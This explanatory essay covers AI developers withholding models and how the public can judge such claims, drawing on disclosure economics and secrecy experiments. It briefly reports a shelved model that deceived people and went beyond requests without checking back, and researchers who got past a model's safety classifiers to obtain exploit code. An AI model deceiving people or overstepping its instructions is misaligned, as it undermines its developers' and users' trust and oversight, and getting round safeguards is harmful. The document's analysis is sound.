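# Withheld AI capabilities: how the public reads non-release and what could make it credible

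## What it means to withhold an AI capability

An AI developer withholds a capability when it decides not to release a model, or something a model can do, to the general public. A model here is a large trained program, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers usually give safety as the reason. They may fear that someone would use the model to break into computers or make a biological weapon, or they may have found that the model itself deceives people and oversteps its instructions. Some people see such a decision as caution. Others see it as publicity, or suspect that the company and its partners are keeping something valuable to themselves, or that powerful people are hiding a technology from everyone else.

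Colleagues used to expect AI researchers who published a paper to put the program online too, where anyone could download it. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how the field shares its work, notes that sharing has the benefit of letting other scientists verify that a model performs as its makers describe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Solaiman's scale of release options, which runs from fully closed models through staged release and hosted access (users send requests to a model on someone else's computers) to downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and full openness. A developer can monitor users of a hosted model and cut them off, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

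Release is also different from access. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a model with free weights may need more computing power than many researchers can afford. A subscriber may also lose access to a model because the company has run short of machines. Neither case counts as withholding, though outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference.

### Forms of withholding

In the plainest form of withholding, a company does not release the model at all. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, a few hours after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company had seen what it considered high levels of deception, and a readiness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

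In a staged release, the developer puts out weaker versions first and stronger ones later, and looks for misuse in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. When it released the largest version, nine months after the first, OpenAI described the staged release as a test case for developers of future, more powerful models.

Restricted access means that only selected organisations may use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to companies and open-source developers responsible for critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

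A developer can also release a model and block part of what it can do. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to an older, weaker model. It gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that trigger the block below 5%, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biologist would have met the block routinely. OpenAI made a similar split in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of the model it later shelved) but kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group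 of trusted testers, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Internal use is harder to see because it needs no announcement. The developer keeps the model from outsiders and uses it to write code or do research. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Mills also reported that people at the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

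Finally, a government can order a developer to withhold a model, as the United States did on 12 June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

One line of models can pass through several of these forms quickly. In under three months, Anthropic's Mythos-class models went from restricted access to public release with some abilities blocked, then were shut down by government order and later restored. Whether Anthropic "released Mythos" therefore depends on the model, the abilities and the date in question.

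### Who hears the announcement

There is no single public for such a decision. The audiences differ in what they can check and in what they stand to lose.

Most people cannot run a withheld model or tell a serious software flaw from a trivial one, so they have to judge the company instead of the evidence. They can, however, see who has access. When Fable 5 appeared alongside its less restricted counterpart, some early users called the arrangement a "preview of AI inequality", as Barlow reported in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (2026).

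Security and research specialists know what evidence to ask for but may not get it. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that the model was probably less bad than its makers said, but admitted that there was a lot he did not know because he had not been able to use it. Specialists also have their own interests. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American in *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* that security officers and vendors have a rational incentive to point out the worst that a new development could do. A loud reaction from the profession is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it may seem.

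Customers mostly want to know whether they can get the model and whether they can rely on keeping it. The model could also harm them. German banks, for instance, consulted the authorities about Mythos Preview because of what it might do to their systems.

Rival firms are better placed to judge the announcement than anyone else outside the company, because they can compare it with similar models of their own. They also learn from it that the capability is achievable. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release. A rival may also be one of the chosen partners. Google, which builds competing models, was in the first Glasswing group.

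For foreign governments, an American company's safety decision also determines whose defenders get the tool first. The June order made this more pressing. When Washington began to restore Mythos 5, American organisations got it back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A ministry in a country still waiting had good reason to care who got access first, whether or not it believed in the danger.

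### The six claims

A developer that withholds a model on safety grounds asks all these audiences to believe six things, though it seldom spells them all out.

1. The ability exists. The evidence is the model's performance on hard tasks, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The developer holds it because only the developer, and those it admits, can run the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, where Anthropic's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. A reader without access cannot rerun that comparison.

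2. The ability is dangerous. This depends on how much harm a real attacker could do against real defences, which a high test score does not settle. The developer has the results of its own misuse tests and, more awkwardly, the dangerous outputs themselves. It may let an outside tester in, as Anthropic did with the UK's AI Security Institute, but it decides whom to admit.

3. Release would add to the danger. Here the evidence is a comparison with what people can already do using other tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that a release memorandum list the classes of people who might misuse a model and estimate each one's chance of getting the ability with and without release. Other developers' public models are open to anyone for such a comparison. The withheld model's results, and often the list of tasks that worried the developer, are not.

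4. The model really is withheld. Access records, and the security around the weights, would bear on this, and both sit inside the company. So little is public that, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), outsiders cannot tell whether companies introduce new models to their own staff in stages or open them to the whole workforce at once.

5. The motive is safety. Minutes, revenue forecasts and figures on spare computing capacity would help to show what drove the decision. These are the company's private papers, and some of the reasons may never have reached paper.

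6. Someone will review the withholding, and it can end. A written condition for release, with a date for looking at it again, would be good evidence. The developer normally drafts the condition and also judges whether it has met it. In April Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and in June it decided that they were. For wider vetted access to Mythos 5 there was no clear timeline, Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

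Each of these can be true while others are false. For example, a model could be as dangerous as its maker says, and the maker could still be withholding it for commercial reasons. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. Participants suggested that this could give a company a serious advantage, for instance by speeding up its own research. One expected companies to sell cheaper models derived from a strong one but never release the strong one, because selling it would be uneconomical and rivals might copy it.

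A company can also have several motives at once, which makes the fifth claim the hardest to settle. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing Mythos. If so, a profit motive is less likely, since the publicity would have to be worth billions to cover the loss. But the lost revenue depends on how many customers Anthropic could have served. When it released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. The classifiers on Fable 5 also make motives hard to judge. Anthropic's stated reason for blocking attempts to copy the model is that copies could spread without safeguards. The block also protects the company from competitors, and outsiders can't tell from the block alone which purpose mattered more.

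The second claim can also be true when the third is false. The order of June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and obtained, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to a range of other models, including much weaker ones already on the market, and all of them could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the code was of some use to an attacker, but Fable 5's release added nothing because attackers could already get such code from other models. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back, but outsiders can use the models it tested, so they could check the result once they had the details of the task.

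On the fourth claim, withholding a model does not make the public safe from it. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This matters most when the concern is the model's own conduct, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives users can also deceive its developer's employees.

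### The conflict between proof and secrecy

The best evidence for the first three claims is the model itself, but a developer that gives the model to everyone who doubts the claims has released it. Showing only the model's output avoids this problem, but is safe only when the output is harmless. For example, Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude that could do advanced mathematics, and one of the company's mathematicians used it to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without the model, and sharing it harms nobody. A method of breaking into a widely used operating system is also strong evidence of what the model can do, but anyone who receives it can use it.

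When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues described several of them only in the abstract and acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They could fully explain a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, because its maintainers had already fixed it. They could not name another affected program, which keeps cloud customers' systems separate. In place of the details, they published hash commitments, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. These will let readers confirm later that nobody has altered the documents.

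Readers had to judge thousands of flaws from a small, non-random sample. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's own severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but the company had sent them the flaws it ranked as most severe. Carlini and colleagues say their estimate of over a thousand further critical flaws holds only if the remaining flaws resemble those 198.

The conflict eases with time in some fields more than in others. Once engineers have fixed a software flaw, the developer can publish the details at much less risk, and Anthropic promised to publish them within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A method for making a virus more dangerous can't be patched the way software can, so a developer that withholds a model for its biological abilities may never be able to safely show the public why.

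A government can also order a model withheld without explaining its reasons in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordering the company to cut off access to Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had to infer the concern from what officials told it and from a report it believed was the source.

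The conflict is much milder for the last three claims. A hacker gains little from knowing how many employees use a withheld model or when a board will reconsider it. Some security details do need to stay private, and companies have commercial reasons to keep revenue forecasts private. But the model's danger does not explain silence on these points, and a developer that cites it there should give a separate reason.

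## What a rational listener can infer from a refusal to disclose

The public faces much the same problem with a withheld model as a buyer does with a product they can't inspect, because the developer or seller knows more and chooses what to show. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their theory specifies fairly precisely when a listener should infer something unfavorable from a speaker's silence. It assumes that the listener knows what the speaker wants and draws every available inference. Experiments can test whether real audiences reason this way.

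### Unravelling

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what a seller without competitors would reveal if it could stay silent but not lie. One of his examples is a closed box that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can label it with the exact number, label it "at least six", or leave it unlabelled. Buyers know that the seller knows the number.

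In a smaller version, the box holds 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 apples with equal probability, and each apple is worth a dollar. If no seller labelled the box, buyers would pay the average, 50 dollars. A seller with 75 or 100 apples would then do better by labelling it. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that an unlabelled box holds 0, 25 or 50 apples, and they offer 25 dollars. Now a seller with 50 apples does better by labelling the box too. That leaves boxes with 0 or 25 apples, worth 12.50 dollars on average, so a seller with 25 also labels the box. Only the empty box stays unlabelled, so buyers pay nothing for an unlabelled box.

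In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has said, so they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller expects this and discloses everything, a process economists call unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of his data but can't misreport it. Because he could always reveal everything, he never leaves buyers with an impression worse than the truth. Buyers with correct expectations must also infer the true quality on average, across all possible cases. Since they never underestimate it, they can never overestimate it either. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

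This works only if someone can check the seller's claims. Grossman allows the check to come after the sale, as when a jeweller guarantees a diamond's weight and takes it back if it turns out lighter. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Too dangerous to release" is closer to the doctor's claim, but Anthropic's count of 181 working attacks on Firefox is more like the diamond's weight, provided that someone outside the company eventually gets to repeat the test.

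Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman can show his best items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. Such a buyer would treat the 198 flaws that Anthropic's contractors reviewed as the most serious, and would not assume that the thousands of others were as bad.

### When silence is ambiguous

Milgrom pointed out that his main result holds only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied what happens when that statement can't be verified. He wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager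 with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose that half the apple sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove that they haven't. An uncounted box is worth 50 dollars on average. Sellers who have counted 50 or more apples still label their boxes, while those who have counted 0 or 25 stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from the sellers who never counted. The average unlabelled box is then worth about 39 dollars, so silence still lowers the buyer's estimate, but not to zero. If only one seller in ten had never counted, the figure would fall to about 18 dollars, and the only sellers hiding a count would be those with empty boxes. Silence therefore lowers a listener's estimate more when the listener is surer that the speaker has something to disclose.

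The same problem arises when a speaker has many pieces of evidence and can show any subset of them, as a developer can with test results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling fails in several such models when listeners are unsure how much evidence speakers have and speakers cannot prove that they lack evidence.

When an AI company says nothing, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has a powerful unreleased model. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had such models, so further silence from those two is more informative. But a company may also not know what its model can do. If it has never tested the model for help with biological weapons, it has no result to hide, yet outsiders can't tell it apart from a company hiding an alarming result.

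When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's help with machine-learning research without telling users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic was withholding it. After protests, Anthropic began to notify users when the restriction applied.

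A leak can sometimes reveal whether someone who stayed silent had information to disclose. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers managers who speak up only after investors have learned bad news elsewhere, to show that things are less bad than feared. Investors can then conclude that the managers had been withholding the information. OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a few hours after a newspaper reported the decision, so the company presumably had the test results already. The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI had planned to stay silent, because a company that was about to announce the decision anyway could have responded just as quickly.

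### When disclosure does harm

Unravelling can also fail because disclosure is costly. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat this and Dye's problem as one. Each speaker has information worth *x* and faces a cost of disclosure *c*, which the listener can't see. A speaker who has no information counts as one with an infinite cost. If *P* is the value that listeners assign to a silent speaker, then in equilibrium

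*P* = E[ *x* | *x* < *P* + *c* ]

Listeners value a silent speaker at the average of all those who would lose by speaking. If every seller had to spend 70 dollars to open a box, nobody would open one, because even the seller with 100 apples would keep only 30 dollars, while an unlabelled box would sell for 50 dollars, the average for all boxes. Buyers would therefore learn nothing from a missing label.

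Disclosing an AI capability tends to do more harm the greater the capability is. Suppose that in the apple market, opening a box of 100 does so much damage that no seller would do it at any price, while the other boxes can be opened without harm. The unlabelled boxes then hold 0, 25 or 100 apples and are worth about 42 dollars on average. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box can infer only that it is either the best box or one of the two worst. Someone who hears that a model is too dangerous to demonstrate is in roughly the same position.

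Bertomeu and colleagues describe conditions under which full disclosure occurs even when disclosing is costly. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, the estimated costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which older models with a fixed cost would rule out. A listener should therefore be careful about assuming that a silent speaker is hiding the worst, since the cost of speaking may be large and invisible to the listener.

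A company can't easily plead ignorance or harm when it won't say who uses a withheld model internally or when it will review the decision to withhold it. A listener then has good reason to read its silence sceptically, much as Milgrom describes, but only if there is a way to check an answer. Without one, the public can't verify a company's claim that forty people use its model, so the claim is hardly better than silence. A company that refuses a credible and harmless check gives listeners more reason for suspicion than one that stays silent when no check exists.

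Readers should also be suspicious of vague dates. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who have exact observations of a changing situation, some recent and some old. When certification costs something, people with recent observations may pay for it while those with old ones stay silent. A comparison between a withheld model and the public alternatives can go out of date in months, so a reader should suspect that an undated comparison is old.

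### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two drivers who agree to keep left have good reason to believe each other because both want to avoid a crash. But an AI company may gain when people think its model is extraordinary, whether or not it is, so a truthful company and a bluffing one could make the same announcement.

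*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines what can convey information when words can't. In its example, workers produce either 1 or 2 units of value, and employers can't tell which before hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the others only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the more productive workers get educated, so the employers are right to treat education as a sign of productivity. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

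Education is an informative signal because it costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, both kinds would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. Spence adds in a footnote that education may bring other returns, such as status, and that these belong in the calculation. If status were worth 0.6 to every educated worker, the less productive one would get 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 with education, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. Everyone would then get the education, and employers could no longer use it to tell the workers apart.

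Spence chose job seekers for his model of signaling partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies announce models several times a year, so they have more to lose from a false claim. But this risk restrains them only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim was true.

### Is forgone revenue a costly signal?

80,000 Hours argues that Anthropic lost billions by holding back Mythos Preview, and treats the lost sales as a signal of this kind because a bluffer would not have paid so much. Spence's account also requires that withholding cost less for a company whose model is dangerous than for a bluffer. This is true to some extent. A company that released a dangerous model might face lawsuits and government action, so it gives up less by withholding than the sales figures suggest, while a bluffer with a safe and popular model would give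 up the whole profit.

But a bluffer whose model is weak, or too expensive to run for many customers, gives up very little by withholding it. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs raised the second possibility in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). He shared the concern about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer Mythos at scale.

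The loss from waiting was also limited because Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months later. In April its revenue was running at 30 billion dollars a year, or 5 billion over two months, and its other models kept selling. Anthropic would have lost 2 billion dollars by waiting only if the withheld model could have raised its sales by 40%. That is conceivable, since its annual revenue rate had just risen 58% in a month, but only if it had enough computers to serve the extra demand.

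Withholding a model can also bring the other returns mentioned in Spence's footnote. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working directly with industry partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who help decide what large companies buy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered partners up to 100 million dollars in usage credits, after which they would pay 25 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and 125 dollars per million it produced. Early estimates put this at about five times the price of Anthropic's previous top model. By November restricted access had become an ordinary product line. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the corresponding prices as 8 and 40 dollars for vetted organisations, which can apply through standing programmes.

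Restricted access is also weaker evidence of danger when every company uses it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI put similar limits on GPT-6 Astra while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies' models may well have been dangerous, but once restricted access is the normal way to launch a strong model, a company with a less dangerous one has reason to restrict access too.

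Calling a product dangerous can also hurt the company, because it invites the government to step in, as Anthropic found when the June order shut down its models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have seen this coming. Anthropic's willingness to make the claim despite that risk is some evidence that it was sincere in April, but only if it foresaw the risk.

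Anthropic has also repeated its warnings to investors, whom it can't mislead without legal risk. In its share prospectus, it says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is less evidence of sincerity than it might seem, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and so have reason to include too many. The filing's tone may be more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic talked about danger mainly to attract shareholders, the filing would probably include more of it.

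The revenue Anthropic gave up is weak evidence of danger. Giving up revenue makes a bluff less likely only when the company has a popular model, plenty of spare computing power and little to gain from publicity or paying partners. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra altogether brought in no paying partners, but OpenAI may still have given up little, because a model that deceives its users is also a poor product.

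### An illustrative calculation

A listener can use Bayes' rule to combine several pieces of weak evidence about why a company withheld a model. The listener considers three explanations: the danger is real, the company wants publicity, or it is keeping a valuable ability for insiders. For each new piece of evidence, the listener multiplies the current belief in each explanation by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

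| | Real danger | Publicity | Kept for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| *Chance of a public announcement* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Belief after the announcement | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| *Chance that an evaluator confirms the ability* | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Belief after the confirmation | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| *Chance of a clean audit of use* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
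| Belief after the audit | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The products for the announcement are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.12, which add up to 0.68, so the probability of the first explanation is 0.24 divided by 0.68, or about 0.35. The company would be equally likely to make the announcement under either of the first two explanations, so their ratio stays at three to four. The announcement lowers the probability of the insider reading, because a company that wanted to keep an ability to itself would often say nothing. If the company had kept quiet and the news had leaked, the same assumptions would have raised that probability to 0.56.

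The evaluator's confirmation lowers the probability that the company is withholding the ability for publicity from 0.47 to 0.16, but raises the probability that it is hoarding the ability for profit from 0.18 to 0.28, because a real ability is worth hoarding. The test can't distinguish withholding for safety from withholding for profit, so real danger remains twice as likely as hoarding, as it was before the test. A company accused of hoarding therefore can't rebut the accusation with more test results, which address only the suspicion that it is seeking publicity.

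The audit, which examines who uses the model and for what, has the opposite effect. A clean result lowers the probability of the insider reading to 0.11 but doesn't change the ratio between the danger and publicity readings. The publicity reading therefore becomes slightly more likely, and countering it requires separate evidence.

The result also depends on what the listener means by publicity. If the listener suspects that the ability is real and the company has exaggerated only the danger, an evaluator would be more likely to confirm the ability, perhaps with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2. After a confirmation, the probability would be 0.41 for publicity and 0.39 for real danger, so this listener needs evidence about harm.

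Distrust of the evaluator has a similar effect. A listener who thinks the evaluator would confirm any claim the company made learns nothing from the confirmation and stays at 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18. If the listener still trusts the audit, its clean result moves these beliefs to 0.40, 0.53 and 0.07, so publicity remains the leading explanation. If the listener sees a 50% chance that the evaluator is independent, the confirmation gives 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, about halfway between the results for full trust and no trust.

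Even if every evaluator is honest, a listener can have grounds for doubt when the company chooses which results to publish. Suppose the company brings in three evaluators without announcing it, their errors are independent, and it publishes only a favourable report. If the claim is a publicity stunt, the chance that at least one evaluator wrongly confirms it is 0.49, compared with 0.2 for a single evaluator. After reading the report, the listener should therefore lower the probability of a stunt only to 0.30. A company could remove this doubt by naming every evaluator before testing starts and letting each of them publish.

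## What experiments show about secrecy and suspicion

Real people have less time and fewer facts than the listener in the economists' models. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people react to blacked-out documents, secret negotiations and closed-door decisions, usually with a government keeping the secret. Secrecy made people more suspicious in some experiments and more impressed in others.

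### Blacked-out documents

TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed fuel vapour in a tank, but some people still believe that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and that the government is hiding it. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) used this belief to test whether blacking out sensitive text in official documents makes people more suspicious.

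They recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave everyone a short article describing both accounts. One group then read three government documents that supported the official account. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added, and a control group read old recipes. The boxes covered only blank space, so both document groups saw the same words. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash on a six-point scale, where a higher score meant stronger belief in the conspiracy.

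The team repeated the study in 2015 with 2,515 new people. This time it told those who saw the redactions that the government had removed details that would threaten aviation safety and national security. In the table, believers are people whose average answer was above the midpoint of the scale.

| | Average belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
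| Recipes (control) | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |

The boxes raised average belief by 0.20 points (0.15 standard deviations, a small effect) in the first study and by 0.15 points in the second. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance and its own replication confirmed the main one, but both studies used the same crash and the same pool of online workers. The team had also expected the boxes to have more effect on people who already tended to believe in conspiracies, but neither study showed this.

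Nyhan (2016) used the result to explain why the US government's decision to withhold 28 pages about the September 11 attacks had fuelled claims of a cover-up, and called such withholding often counterproductive. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because people who read redacted documents did not become more suspicious than people who read recipes in either study. The redactions cancelled most of the documents' reassuring effect in the 2014 study and about half of it in the 2015 study. On this evidence, a company that publishes a partly redacted report loses some of the benefit of publishing but is no worse off than if it had published nothing.

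The 2015 study gave a reason for the redactions close to the one AI developers give, but the redacted documents still reassured people less than the complete ones. The explanation may have helped a little, since redacted documents significantly lowered belief only in that study. But the 2015 study had no group that saw unexplained redactions, so the comparison is between different people a year apart.

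### When secrecy impresses people

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found what looks like the opposite effect in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In one of three experiments, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, people judged documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret. These were two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, according to the researchers' New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* People also thought a national security decision was wiser when they believed it rested on secret information.

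The two sets of results are compatible. Travers and colleagues let people read the secret and asked how good the information was, while Nyhan and colleagues kept people out of an apparent secret and asked whether the government was honest. Someone can believe that an agency has excellent information and is lying about it. With AI, this is the insider reading, in which the ability is real and the company is keeping it for its own advantage.

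If the secrecy heuristic applies to AI companies, a leaked memo about an unreleased model would impress readers more than a press release with the same facts. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports a related effect from two foreign policy survey experiments on nationally representative samples. When anonymous officials partially disclosed secrets, this could raise support for military force because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. A company could exploit this effect by letting unnamed employees hint at what its withheld model can do.

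Older research on scarcity suggests that withholding something also makes people want it more. In 1968 the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed in his commodity theory that people value goods and information more when they are harder to get. Stephen Worchel and colleagues tested the idea in 1975 by asking students to rate cookies from a jar that held either ten or two. Students rated the scarce cookies as more desirable, especially when the supply had just fallen and when they heard that other people's demand had caused the shortage.

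Worchel had also studied censorship in an experiment with Susan Arnold, published in 1973. Students who learned that someone had prevented them from hearing a speech wanted to hear it more, and their opinions moved towards the position that the speaker would have defended. The usual explanation is reactance, the tendency to resist a loss of freedom by wanting the forbidden thing.

These experiments were done on students, decades before researchers began registering their hypotheses in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the redaction studies. They also measure desire better than belief, and a person may badly want a withheld model yet doubt that it is dangerous. But the findings suggest how a sincere safety decision could bring publicity the company never sought, which is one reason publicity after an announcement is poor evidence of the motive behind it.

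### Reputation and reasons

People who can't judge a secret may instead judge whoever is keeping it. In *Belief in conspiracy theories*, Van Prooijen and Jostmann (2013) gave participants information about how moral oil companies were, then asked whether those companies had helped plan the war in Iraq. The information affected answers only when the researchers had first made participants think about uncertainty. A second study, which used an invented newspaper article about an African political leader's death in a car crash, gave similar results.

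The oil study is particularly relevant because it concerns companies. It suggests that an AI company's conduct in unrelated matters, such as its treatment of staff or use of copyrighted books, could affect whether people believe its account of a withheld model. Uncertainty is also hard to avoid, because the company can't show most people the evidence. Two companies could therefore publish the same announcement about equally dangerous models and face very different levels of suspicion.

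How people react to secrecy also depends on the reason for it. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, gave American adults different justifications for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

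Respondents could take these justifications as given, whereas the public has to decide whether an AI company's stated reason is the real one. The redaction study shows that black boxes can raise suspicion even when the stated reason for them is one that many people would consider legitimate. Myrick's result also supports giving a separate reason for each secret. If an AI company cites safety to withhold both a method of attack and embarrassing staff objections, the justified secret will look like the unjustified one.

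### Does openness make people accept a decision?

*Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) provides some of the clearest evidence that secrecy reduces support. Juhl and Hilpert asked 2,575 members of a representative German panel to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half of the respondents read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one. Within each half, the agreement and its likely effects were the same, but the description of the negotiations varied. Some respondents read that all proposals had gone online immediately, some read that the public had seen nothing until the negotiations were over, and the rest read nothing about the process.

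On average, secrecy cut the chance of a positive rating by 16 percentage points. The effect of openness was less consistent. Without any information about the process, 44% of people rated the trade agreement positively. Openness raised this by 11 points and secrecy lowered it by 9. The environmental agreement started at 76%. Openness made no difference to that figure, but secrecy lowered it by 20 points. Openness may therefore add little support for a decision that is already popular, while secrecy may reduce support a lot.

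*Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) describes three experiments on how Americans judge covert foreign interventions. Participants preferred openness only weakly and cared much more about whether the operation had succeeded. Secrecy appeared to reduce support when they weren't told the outcome, but when they were, the outcome mattered far more than the secrecy.

This may explain much of the difference from the German study, in which people knew only that the agreement would probably help the economy or the environment and might do some harm. Withholding an AI model is usually more like the German case. If it prevents an attack, the public sees no result and has to judge the decision by how the company made it.

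*Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, a working paper by De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), distinguishes letting people watch the whole decision process from explaining the decision afterwards. In its experiments, people read about decisions in a school. They accepted the process more readily when they could see the reasoning, but a careful explanation after a closed meeting was usually enough. Watching the meeting increased acceptance further only if the participants argued respectfully and rationally. A company might therefore gain about as much from explaining its decision carefully as from publishing the minutes, and more if the minutes show a hostile argument.

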